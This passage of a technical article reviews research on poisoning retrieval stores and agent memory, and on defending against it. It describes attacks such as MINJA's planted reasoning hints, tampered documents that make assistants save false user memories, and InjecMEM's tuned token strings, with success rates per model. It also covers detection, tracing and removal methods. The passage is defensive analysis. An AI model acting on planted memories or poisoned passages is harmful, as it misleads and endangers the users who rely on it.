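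Most text has no such standard format, and other systems compare whole passages after a search has found them. *RAGuard* (2026) has the model answer once from all the retrieved documents and again with each one left out in turn, so five documents require six answers. Comparing the answers shows how much the result depends on each document. A document that changes the answer on its own could be planted, but it could also be the only one that is up to date. RAGuard has not yet been tested against established attacks such as PoisonedRAG.

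### A guarantee about the majority

RobustRAG, an earlier defence, has the model answer from each passage separately and combines the keywords in the answers. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, propose combining embeddings instead, to avoid running the model so many times. With eight passages and groups of three, their method works as follows:

1. The software forms all 56 possible groups of three passages and joins the three embeddings in each group into one long list of numbers.
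2. It measures the angle between every pair of lists.
3. It picks the group that lies closest to more than half of the others.
4. It averages the three embeddings in that group, giving more weight to passages that are more similar to the question, and passes the result to the model. For a closed model that accepts only text, another model first turns the average back into words.

If only a few passages are poisoned, most groups contain none of them, so the group in the middle of the majority should be clean. The researchers tested this with PoisonedRAG:

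| Model and questions | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, PRA-RAG | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 46% | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 18% | 1% | 58% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 48% | 3% | 55% | 49% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 45% | 1% | 67% | 53% |
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 33% | 1% | 73% | 63% |
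| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 43% | 0% | 55% | 50% |

The attack nearly always failed. With Vicuna, clean accuracy fell by 14 points on Natural Questions and 10 on MS MARCO, although Tan and colleagues write that it stays largely unaffected. An answer took about 6 seconds, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. Time rises quickly with the number of passages, reaching 68 seconds for 16 passages on Natural Questions. Checking a random sample of 200 groups reduced this to 11 seconds.

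The attack in this test was weak. Tan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the eight passages and rounded down, which makes one. Their guarantee needs the clean groups to be a majority. If ε of the *K* passages are poisoned and each group has *n* passages, that means

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Eight retrieved passages form 56 groups of three. If one passage is poisoned, 35 of the groups are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. PoisonedRAG normally plants five passages per question. With groups of three, the method can't tolerate much more than a fifth of the retrieved passages being poisoned, however many there are.

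The guarantee also requires poisoned groups to be clearly separate from clean ones. In describing the attacker, Tan and colleagues say they don't assume this, but in an appendix they call the condition necessary. Without it, the group in the middle of the majority could contain poison. Patil's altered tax figures violate the condition almost completely, because their embeddings are practically identical to those of the originals.

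Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee only limits how far poison can turn the combined embedding. It doesn't ensure that the answer is right. The average limit was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral on Natural Questions and about 100 degrees for Vicuna. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so limits this large rule out little. The low attack success rates are therefore much better evidence for the method than the guarantee.

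### Several checks in a row

An attacker who knows about one check can write text to pass it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) therefore applies one check when a document enters the store, another during the search and a third when the model writes its answer. With all three, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 1% on 100 questions, against an attacker who did not adapt to the defence.

Checks often miss the same poisoned texts, so combining them helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Three checks that each missed 10% of poison independently would together let through only one poisoned text in 1,000. In TriShieldRAG, the checks at search and answer time recover the right answer only while poison is a minority of the retrieved passages, so an attacker who plants enough copies defeats both. A false page signed by a dishonest employee could also pass tests of source, wording and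 embedding, since it may differ from an honest page by only one number.

### One correct advisory against five outdated pages

Suppose five pages in the store recommend "password only" for remote access: an old manual page, a tutorial and three forum answers. This morning the company discovered that intruders were guessing passwords, and it published an advisory telling customers to require a second sign-in step. A customer asks about remote access, and the agent retrieves all six texts.

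A simple vote favours "password only" by five to one. Tan and colleagues' method gives the same result. If it forms pairs from the six texts, 10 of the 15 pairs leave out the advisory, so the tightest majority consists of outdated advice. The rule that stops a single planted passage from changing the answer also stops a single correct one. If a registry like Patil's covered security settings, it would block the advisory because no other source agrees with it.

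If the agent could retrieve every relevant page, the vote would change only after five more pages had repeated the new advice, but a fraudster could win it on the first day by planting six pages.

The vote goes wrong because it treats the old pages as evidence against the advisory. Their authors wrote them before anyone knew about the attacks, so they would recommend "password only" whether the advisory was genuine or fake. In terms of probability, where *G* means that the advisory is genuine and *O* is the content of the old pages,

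$$\frac{P(G\mid O)}{P(\text{not }G\mid O)}=\frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(O\mid \text{not }G)}\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}=1\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

Pages last revised before the advisory came out don't change the odds that it is genuine, however many there are. Those odds depend on how often such notices from this source are genuine. If 99 of the last 100 notices on the company's signed feed were genuine, the agent should probably follow this one. The same text from a new forum account deserves far less trust. A page revised after the advisory can change the odds, because its author could have taken the news into account.

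Patil partly allows for real changes by using a calendar. The IRS announces most new amounts in October or November and applies them from 1 January, so his software flags changes at other times. He reports that the software was right in all eight tests. But real changes don't always follow the calendar. In July 2025, Congress raised that year's standard deduction for a single person from $15,000 to $15,750, and the software would have flagged the correct figure. A calendar wouldn't work for security flaws, which don't follow a schedule.

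Another option is to give the model both versions and let it decide. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found this unreliable, because models can detect that retrieved documents contradict each other and still act on the poisoned claim. The paper's defence controls which information reaches each part of the system. It cut attack success by 92.4% relative to an undefended system on five collections.

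### A defence designed for changing evidence

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, address this conflict directly. Their system is meant to resist planted pages while still accepting real changes. It first has a model answer the question from each retrieved page separately, and discards pages that give no useful answer. A second model estimates how strongly each pair of answers agrees ($M_{ij}$) or conflicts ($C_{ij}$). RADAR then keeps some pages ($y_i=1$) and drops others ($y_i=0$), choosing the combination with the lowest total cost:

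$$E(y)=\sum_i\left[y_iF_i+(1-y_i)S_i\right]+\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}\,\lvert y_i-y_j\rvert$$

$S_i$ is the penalty for dropping page *i*, and is high if the page agrees with many others and ranks near the top. $F_i$ is the penalty for keeping it, and is high if it conflicts with pages that many others support. The last term adds a penalty for keeping one page while dropping another that agrees with it. A standard algorithm finds the exact best combination in a few milliseconds.

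In the advisory example, suppose the second model scores every pair perfectly, as 1 or 0. The advisory agrees with no other page, so the penalty for dropping it is 0. It conflicts with all five old pages, so the penalty for keeping it is 1. Keeping the old pages adds no penalty, because they conflict only with the advisory, which has no support. RADAR therefore drops the advisory, even if it ranks first.

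RADAR also remembers its previous answer and treats it as another page. It updates its confidence in that answer with Bayes' rule:

$$S_{\text{old}}=\frac{\pi L}{\pi L+(1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

Here π is the earlier confidence and *L* is the average agreement between the old answer and the new search results. Suppose RADAR was 90% confident in "password only" yesterday, and that advice became dangerous today. Five of the six pages still agree with it, so *L* is 5/6 and confidence rises to 98%. The formula counts the same five pages as new evidence each time, although nobody has revised them. With perfect scores, RADAR would switch to the new advice once four of the six pages contained it.

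This can still work well for facts that many sites update, such as who holds a public office. Chen and colleagues collected 500 questions whose answers may change over time, with 50 web pages per question for each of several years. They then added false pages at different ranks:

| False page | Accuracy, undefended | Attack success, undefended | Accuracy, RADAR | Attack success, RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
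| None | 70.8% | – | 74.0% | – |
| Ranked 1st | 25.7% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 17.5% |
| Ranked 25th | 35.4% | 43.4% | 69.4% | 7.2% |
| Ranked 50th | 30.8% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 6.0% |

Part of RADAR's large advantage under attack may come from the fact that the undefended system also received all the pages from earlier years, including outdated ones. Without an attack, another defence called InstructRAG reached 83.1% accuracy, higher than RADAR's, when it received only the previous answer instead of the old pages.

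Chen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to fool the model that compares answers. The planted text answers "A or B" so that it doesn't clearly contradict the correct answer, A. This made little difference. On a separate set of current-affairs questions, with the planted text ranked first among 50 pages, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 5% for the ordinary version.

Attack success on the same questions rose from 5% to 30% when the researchers planted instructions in more pages, the top three of the 50. Three pages are far from a majority, but a few planted pages may outweigh the ones that answer the question because many retrieved pages don't answer it.

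The paper describes two failures that resemble the advisory case. In the first, a question asks who won the FIFA Men's World Cup, and the expected answer for 2016 is Real Madrid. (The question is badly worded, since Real Madrid won the Club World Cup that year.) Only one retrieved page gave this answer. When the researchers planted a false page above it, RADAR discarded the correct page and kept its answer from the year before. The second failure involved no attacker. Two journalists shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, but because the reporting was unclear, the model extracted only Maria Ressa's name from many pages. RADAR treated this incomplete answer as the consensus and dropped the full one.

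RADAR takes 21 seconds per question with 10 pages and 87 seconds with 50, because the model has to answer from every page. The undefended system takes 2 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a research report but not for a customer waiting in a chat.

### What fixed collections leave untested

Pathmanathan et al. and Tan et al. tested their defences on fixed collections, in which each question keeps the same correct answer. A method that always favours established text scores well in such a test because that text is always correct. Patil's main test has the same limitation, since it used one set of IRS publications and every figure that differed from the accepted one was an attack.

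RADAR's test includes real changes, but its snapshots are a year apart. By the later snapshot, news sites and encyclopedias have usually published the change, and most sources may already give the new answer. The test therefore doesn't measure what happens in the first hours after a change, when a customer most needs the advisory and few sources have repeated it.

These studies also do not measure how long a correct but unsupported text would stay suppressed, or whether a limit chosen for today's collection would still work after months of new text. Attackers could learn from each refusal and adjust their next attempt.

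An operator can test part of this without planting anything. If the store keeps old versions, the operator can take past corrections that proved genuine and run each one through the checks against the store as it stood on the day the correction arrived. This measures what share of them the checks would have refused, and how long each would have waited for enough other pages to agree with it. Security corrections are worth examining separately, because a low average could hide the few refusals that leave customers' folders open to intruders.

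## Removing poisoned content and its copies

Some planted text will get past even the best checks. Suppose the support agent has given out the fraudster's phone number, and a customer complains. The company has to find the text behind the answer, stop the agent from reading it, look for related entries and copies, delete them, and make sure no backup restores them.

If the forum's moderators delete the fraudster's post, the store's copy stays searchable until the next fetch, and even then it disappears only if the software removes entries whose source is gone. A new fetch also doesn't remove anything derived from the post, such as a summary or a note in the agent's memory. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromised tool that plants records in an agent's memory. Repairing the tool doesn't end the attack, because the records stay in memory.

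Deleting only the store's copy also fails if the post is still on the forum, because the next fetch adds the missing text again.

### From a bad answer to the text behind it

If the company logged the results of each search, it already has a short list of chunks that may be poisoned. Term matching can also find every chunk that contains a distinctive string, such as the fraudulent phone number, including chunks that no customer's question has retrieved yet. It misses copies that write the number differently, and many false answers contain no distinctive string.

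*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for those cases called RAGForensics. It needs a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It searches the store again and shows each result to a language model, which judges whether the passage pushes towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. It sets aside the passages that do and repeats the search until it has found as many clean passages as the agent normally reads. If the fraudster planted five posts and the agent reads five passages, the first round might flag all five posts and the second might find five clean passages, which would take ten judgements in total.

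The researchers collected 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on each of three collections, with five planted texts per question. The ranges cover the three attacks:

| Collection | Honest passages wrongly flagged | Planted passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.4–1.6% | 0–0.4% |
| HotpotQA | 1.6–2.4% | 1.2–3.2% |
| MS MARCO | 1.2–2.7% | 0–0.8% |

RAGForensics worked about as well with 40 planted texts per question as with five. It still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts when they were disguised with either a claim to support the correct answer or the correct answer itself.

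These tests are easier than a real investigation because they probably contain few honest passages that support the wrong answer. If a customer complains about the advice to use "password only", RAGForensics should flag the old manual page, the tutorial and the three forum answers that all recommend it. The company should remove these from search even though nobody planted them.

A dishonest report would do more damage. If the fraudster reports the company's real phone number as a wrong answer, the tool will flag the legitimate pages that list it, and an operator who automatically deletes flagged passages will delete the contact page. Someone should therefore confirm that the answer is false before removing anything.

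The wrong answer may also come from the model itself. To test for this, the researchers remove the passages RAGForensics flagged and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, they conclude that poisoning didn't cause it, though the tool could have missed a planted passage. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim to produce random errors instead of one chosen answer.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker deliberately hides the link between the planted text and the answer. The team's new tool, RAGOrigin, gives the model groups of passages in order of their similarity to the question and checks which groups reproduce the bad answer. It then scores each passage by how well it matches the question and how much it contributes to the bad answer, and uses the scores to separate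 planted passages from legitimate ones. The researchers tested it against 15 attacks and on seven collections, one of which held 16.7 million texts. They too assume that users report errors honestly.

Sometimes only one sentence on a page is false, for example if an intruder has changed the phone number on the company's own contact page. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a method that uses the logged search results to trace an answer to a chunk and then to a span of characters within it. The operator could then correct that sentence and keep the rest of the page.

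All these tools start from an answer that somebody already suspects. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which looks for poisoning before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the model:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\rVert_2$$

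Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*-th token and *y* is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The value measures how much a small change to the token's embedding would change the probability that the model produces this phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and looks for phrases that recur across passages. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase as *y*, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens again appear in several passages.

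TRACE caught more than 90% of poisoned result sets with nearly every model tested, but it needed a different setting to keep false alarms below 10% of clean sets. At a middle setting, tested with three models, it caught 88% of poisoned sets and gave false alarms on 13% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 questions retrieved poisoned content, that setting would produce about 88 correct alarms and 1,300 false ones. False alarms rose to 39% on 17 result sets in which at least three clean passages supported the right answer, because TRACE detects agreement among passages but not whether they are poisoned.

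TRACE was also much faster than RAGForensics, taking 1.2 seconds per question with one model, compared with 9 for RAGForensics. But that comparison used TRACE's most sensitive setting and left out false alarms. The researchers recommend TRACE only for a first screening. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most closed models, and it isn't designed to catch a single planted text. It can still give an investigator phrases to search for across the whole store. On two of the three collections, those phrases contained part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

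### How much to take out of search

Once the company finds the fraudster's post, it should hide the post from searches before investigating further. It then has to decide what else to hide, because the same account may have posted the number in other threads, or someone may have tampered with everything that arrived in the same update.

To find related entries, the store needs each entry's lineage, the record that links it to its source, version, batch and derived copies. In the design by Xu and colleagues, lineage also includes the embedding model's version and the document from which software cut the chunk. An operator can then hide everything with the same source or batch without rebuilding the index. The researchers compared three scopes:

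| What the operator hides | Poison caught | "Collateral removal" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the affected source | 100% | about 83% |
| Everything from the affected batch | 100% | about 43% |
| The exact items | 100% | 0% |

The paper gives no formula for collateral removal, so the percentages could mean two different things. If they are the share of hidden items that were honest, hiding by source removed about five honest items for every planted one, and hiding by batch removed about three honest items for every four planted ones. If they are the share of all honest items that disappeared, hiding by source emptied most of the store. Under both readings, hiding by source caused more collateral removal than hiding by batch, as one would expect, since a source usually contributes more than one batch.

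The perfect result for exact items assumes that the operator knows which items are poisoned. If the company hides only the one post it knows about and the fraudster has planted four more, customers will keep getting his number. Xu and colleagues advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence supports, such as the whole source if an intruder has taken over a publisher's account, or one batch if a single update looks suspicious.

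Because hiding is reversible, a company can start with a broad scope and narrow it as staff clear honest items. It might immediately hide everything from the fraudster's account and all forum posts from the past week that contain a phone number. Some useful answers would be unavailable for a day or two. Hiding the whole forum would remove far more of them, and a vandal who knew the company did this could shut down a source with one bad post.

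If the index itself does the filtering, revoking an item takes effect after a short delay, as hiding an expired one does. Xu and colleagues found that revoked items still appeared in about 29% to 48% of searches run immediately after the change on Milvus Lite, but in none when a separate program filtered the results. The operator should therefore repeat the customer's question, and a few rewordings of it, before telling anyone the problem is fixed.

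### Purging it for good

Hidden text still takes up space in the index, and a later mistake could make it searchable again, so the company should also purge it. The company should first save a copy somewhere the agent can't search, because investigators may need it to work out who planted the text and which customers saw it.

Restoring a backup can also bring back purged content. Suppose the store makes a backup every night, and two backups included the fraudster's post before the company purged it. If a disk fails a week later and staff restore one of those backups, the post returns. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping tombstones, which are records that an item was revoked, and say that the store must apply them whenever it restores or rebuilds its contents. The tombstones have to last as long as any copy of the item does. If the company keeps backups for 90 days, a tombstone that expires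 after 30 leaves two months in which a restore could bring the post back.

The company should keep the list of tombstones separately from the database and apply it to a restored store before any searches run. If the list is only in the database, restoring an old backup will replace it with a version from before the poisoning was discovered.

When the operator rebuilds the index with a new embedding model, the entries may get new identifiers, and a tombstone that names only the old index entry will then match nothing. The tombstone should therefore also name the source document and its version, and record a hash of the text. The hash helps block exact copies that arrive from another address, but the fraudster can get around it by changing one word.

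Xu and colleagues did not test purging times, restores or rebuilds, so their results give much stronger support for hiding content than for the later steps. An operator can test those steps by purging a harmless made-up document, restoring an old backup on a spare machine, and rebuilding the index, searching for the document after each step.

### Cached answers and summaries

Many systems save answers to common questions and reuse them, which is cheaper than running the model again. Suppose the agent gave out the fraudulent number at 9:30 and its software keeps saved answers for 24 hours. Searches stopped returning the post at 14:05, but customers who asked the same question could still get the number for another 19 hours. Some systems also reuse an answer when a new question's embedding is close to an old one's, so customers who word the question differently may get the number too.

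The quickest remedy is to empty the whole cache, which makes answers slower and more expensive until the cache refills. A more selective method is to save, with each answer, the identifiers of the chunks that were in the model's context. When the operator revokes a chunk, software can delete every answer that might depend on it.

Summaries are harder to find. If software condenses each forum thread into a paragraph every night, the paragraph differs from the fraudster's post in wording, hash and embedding. A search for the phone number finds the summary only if it repeats the number. If the software recorded which posts went into the summary, the operator can use this lineage to find it regardless of its wording. The operator can then generate a new summary from the remaining posts instead of losing the whole thread.

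None of this protects customers who already have the number. The company should use its log of past answers to identify and warn them.

### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent's memory is an extreme case of a store that updates quickly. The agent can use a note almost as soon as it has written it, so the freshness delay is close to zero. If nobody reviews the note, the unvetted exposure lasts as long as the note does. In some assistants, a separate program reads each conversation and decides what to save only after the conversation ends, when the user may already have left.

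A note may not need to match the question to enter the context. According to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT includes all of a user's saved memories, while other systems search for the relevant ones.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant such notes just by using the agent. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that save past questions with the reasoning they used and retrieve similar cases as examples. In the medical version, the attacker asks about a patient and adds a false hint that the records are now under another patient's number. The agent includes this claim in its reasoning, which software then saves. The attacker repeats the process with shorter and shorter hints, until the saved question looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still contains the false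 claim. When someone else asks about the patient, the agent retrieves these cases and looks up the wrong person.

Across agents for medical records, shopping and multiple-choice questions, an average of 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded. The agents later followed the planted reasoning in 76.8% of test questions. The rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

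The conditions favoured the attacker. All users shared one memory, which started empty or with only four records. For the medical and shopping agents, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones. None of the ordinary questions concerned the targeted patient or product, so the only records on that subject were the planted ones. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but stayed above 80% on another set and for the shopping agent. A larger memory alone may therefore not be enough protection. An agent that has handled thousands of real cases, including many about the targeted patient, would be a much better test.

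Separate memories for each user would stop the basic version of MINJA, though Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could take over someone's account. In *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. The user asks an assistant to work with a document that someone has tampered with, and the document leads the assistant to save a false memory about the user, such as a favourite brand or where to send exported files. The memory then affects later conversations in which the document no longer appears.

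The researchers used 500 pairs of a document and a false memory that targeted the assistant's conversation, such as its view of the user's preferences, and 200 that targeted its actions. They generated the planted text automatically, revising it after each failure. The first two columns below show how often the model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory. The last shows how often it acted on such a memory in a related task, once the memory was in its context:

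| Model | Saved, conversation | Saved, actions | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The paper's introduction calls the 60–89% in the last column a retrieval rate, but it counts only cases in which the memory had already been retrieved. When a separate model chose the memories, it retrieved the false one in 94–98% of related tasks and 13–18% of unrelated ones. With all the steps combined, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. It succeeded in 41–74% of conversations on a related subject.

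The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the public websites for ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the trial shows that the attack works on real products but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

InjecMEM needs only one interaction. The attacker submits a message that combines many terms from a subject, such as health, with a string of tokens tuned to make the model give a particular response. The subject terms help later searches find the message, and the tuned string affects the model once the message is in its context. The attacker needs access to the model's internal calculations to tune the string, so the basic attack requires an open model.

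In the main test, Tian and colleagues filled the memory system MemoryOS with conversations on 19 subjects and planted one message per attack. MemoryOS retrieved the planted text and produced the attacker's chosen response for 35.6% of questions on the subject. In MemGPT, another such system, the figure was 18.1%. The text became harder to retrieve as the memory grew. For the subjects the paper lists separately, searches found it for 52–75% of first questions after the attack, but for only 30–47% of the first 50 questions.

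After the attack, the researchers added only conversations on other subjects, which probably helped the planted text keep its place in the results. They also tested systems that save the original wording. Rewriting the text before storing it might break up the tuned string, but a false claim in ordinary language would survive.

### What would make memory safer

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to save memories from outside documents. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simple instruction hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories about conversation. An automatically improved instruction lowered this to 1.2%, but it rose to 15.2% when the attacker adapted the text. With Kimi K2.6, the improved instruction allowed 6.2% of ordinary attacks and 64.6% of adapted ones. Neither instruction stopped the models from saving what users directly asked them to remember.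 The researchers don't report whether the models also failed to save useful details from honest documents, which would be the more likely side effect.

Screening can also flag legitimate questions. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o flag any risky question before it reached the agent. On one set of medical records, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate ones. For the shopping agent, it flagged no legitimate questions but missed 82 of 135 attacks.

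Recording each note's origin would make a false note much easier to find later, though it wouldn't keep the note out. The record should list the conversation, the user and every outside text the agent had read when it wrote the note. When the company discovers the fraudster's post, it can hide every note that may depend on it. As with removal by source, most of the hidden notes may be fine. If the agent had read ten forum posts before writing a note, the note becomes suspect when any one of them turns out to be false. The company could also bar notes based on public text from influencing actions, such as changing a setting, but then the agent couldn't act on a genuine solution it found on the forum.

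User confirmation works well for notes about the user. If a note falsely says that a user asked for his files to be sent to an unfamiliar address, he will probably notice when asked to confirm it. He is much less able to judge whether a support number is genuine. Frequent requests also annoy people, and anyone who has to approve 20 notes a day will soon approve them without reading. To reduce the number of requests, an assistant could ask only about notes that it wrote after reading outside text and that would change what it does. In a shared memory, someone other than the person who supplied the text has to confirm the note. MINJA's shopping agent saved only cases in which it had satisfied the user, but this did little to stop the attack because the attacker was the user.

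An expiry date limits how long an undetected note can do harm. Dong and colleagues argue that it wouldn't stop MINJA, because an attacker can plant a record just before the victim uses the agent, but they didn't test this. Expiry is more useful against a false memory that has no effect until a suitable conversation occurs weeks later. However, the agent also forgets true things. If notes expire after 30 days, a customer who needs large print has to say so again every month. Copies must also keep the original expiry date. If the agent rewrites an old note and the new version gets another 30 days, a false claim can last indefinitely.

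Developers could also let the agent save facts but not rules. It could then remember which version of the program a customer has, but not an instruction to send every file to a certain address. This would also block rules that users want, such as "always answer in French". Users could enter those themselves on a settings page that the agent can't edit, though this would take some extra work. An attacker can also easily disguise a rule as a fact about what the user prefers, and the central claim in MINJA's medical attack, that one patient's records are under another's number, is already a statement of fact.
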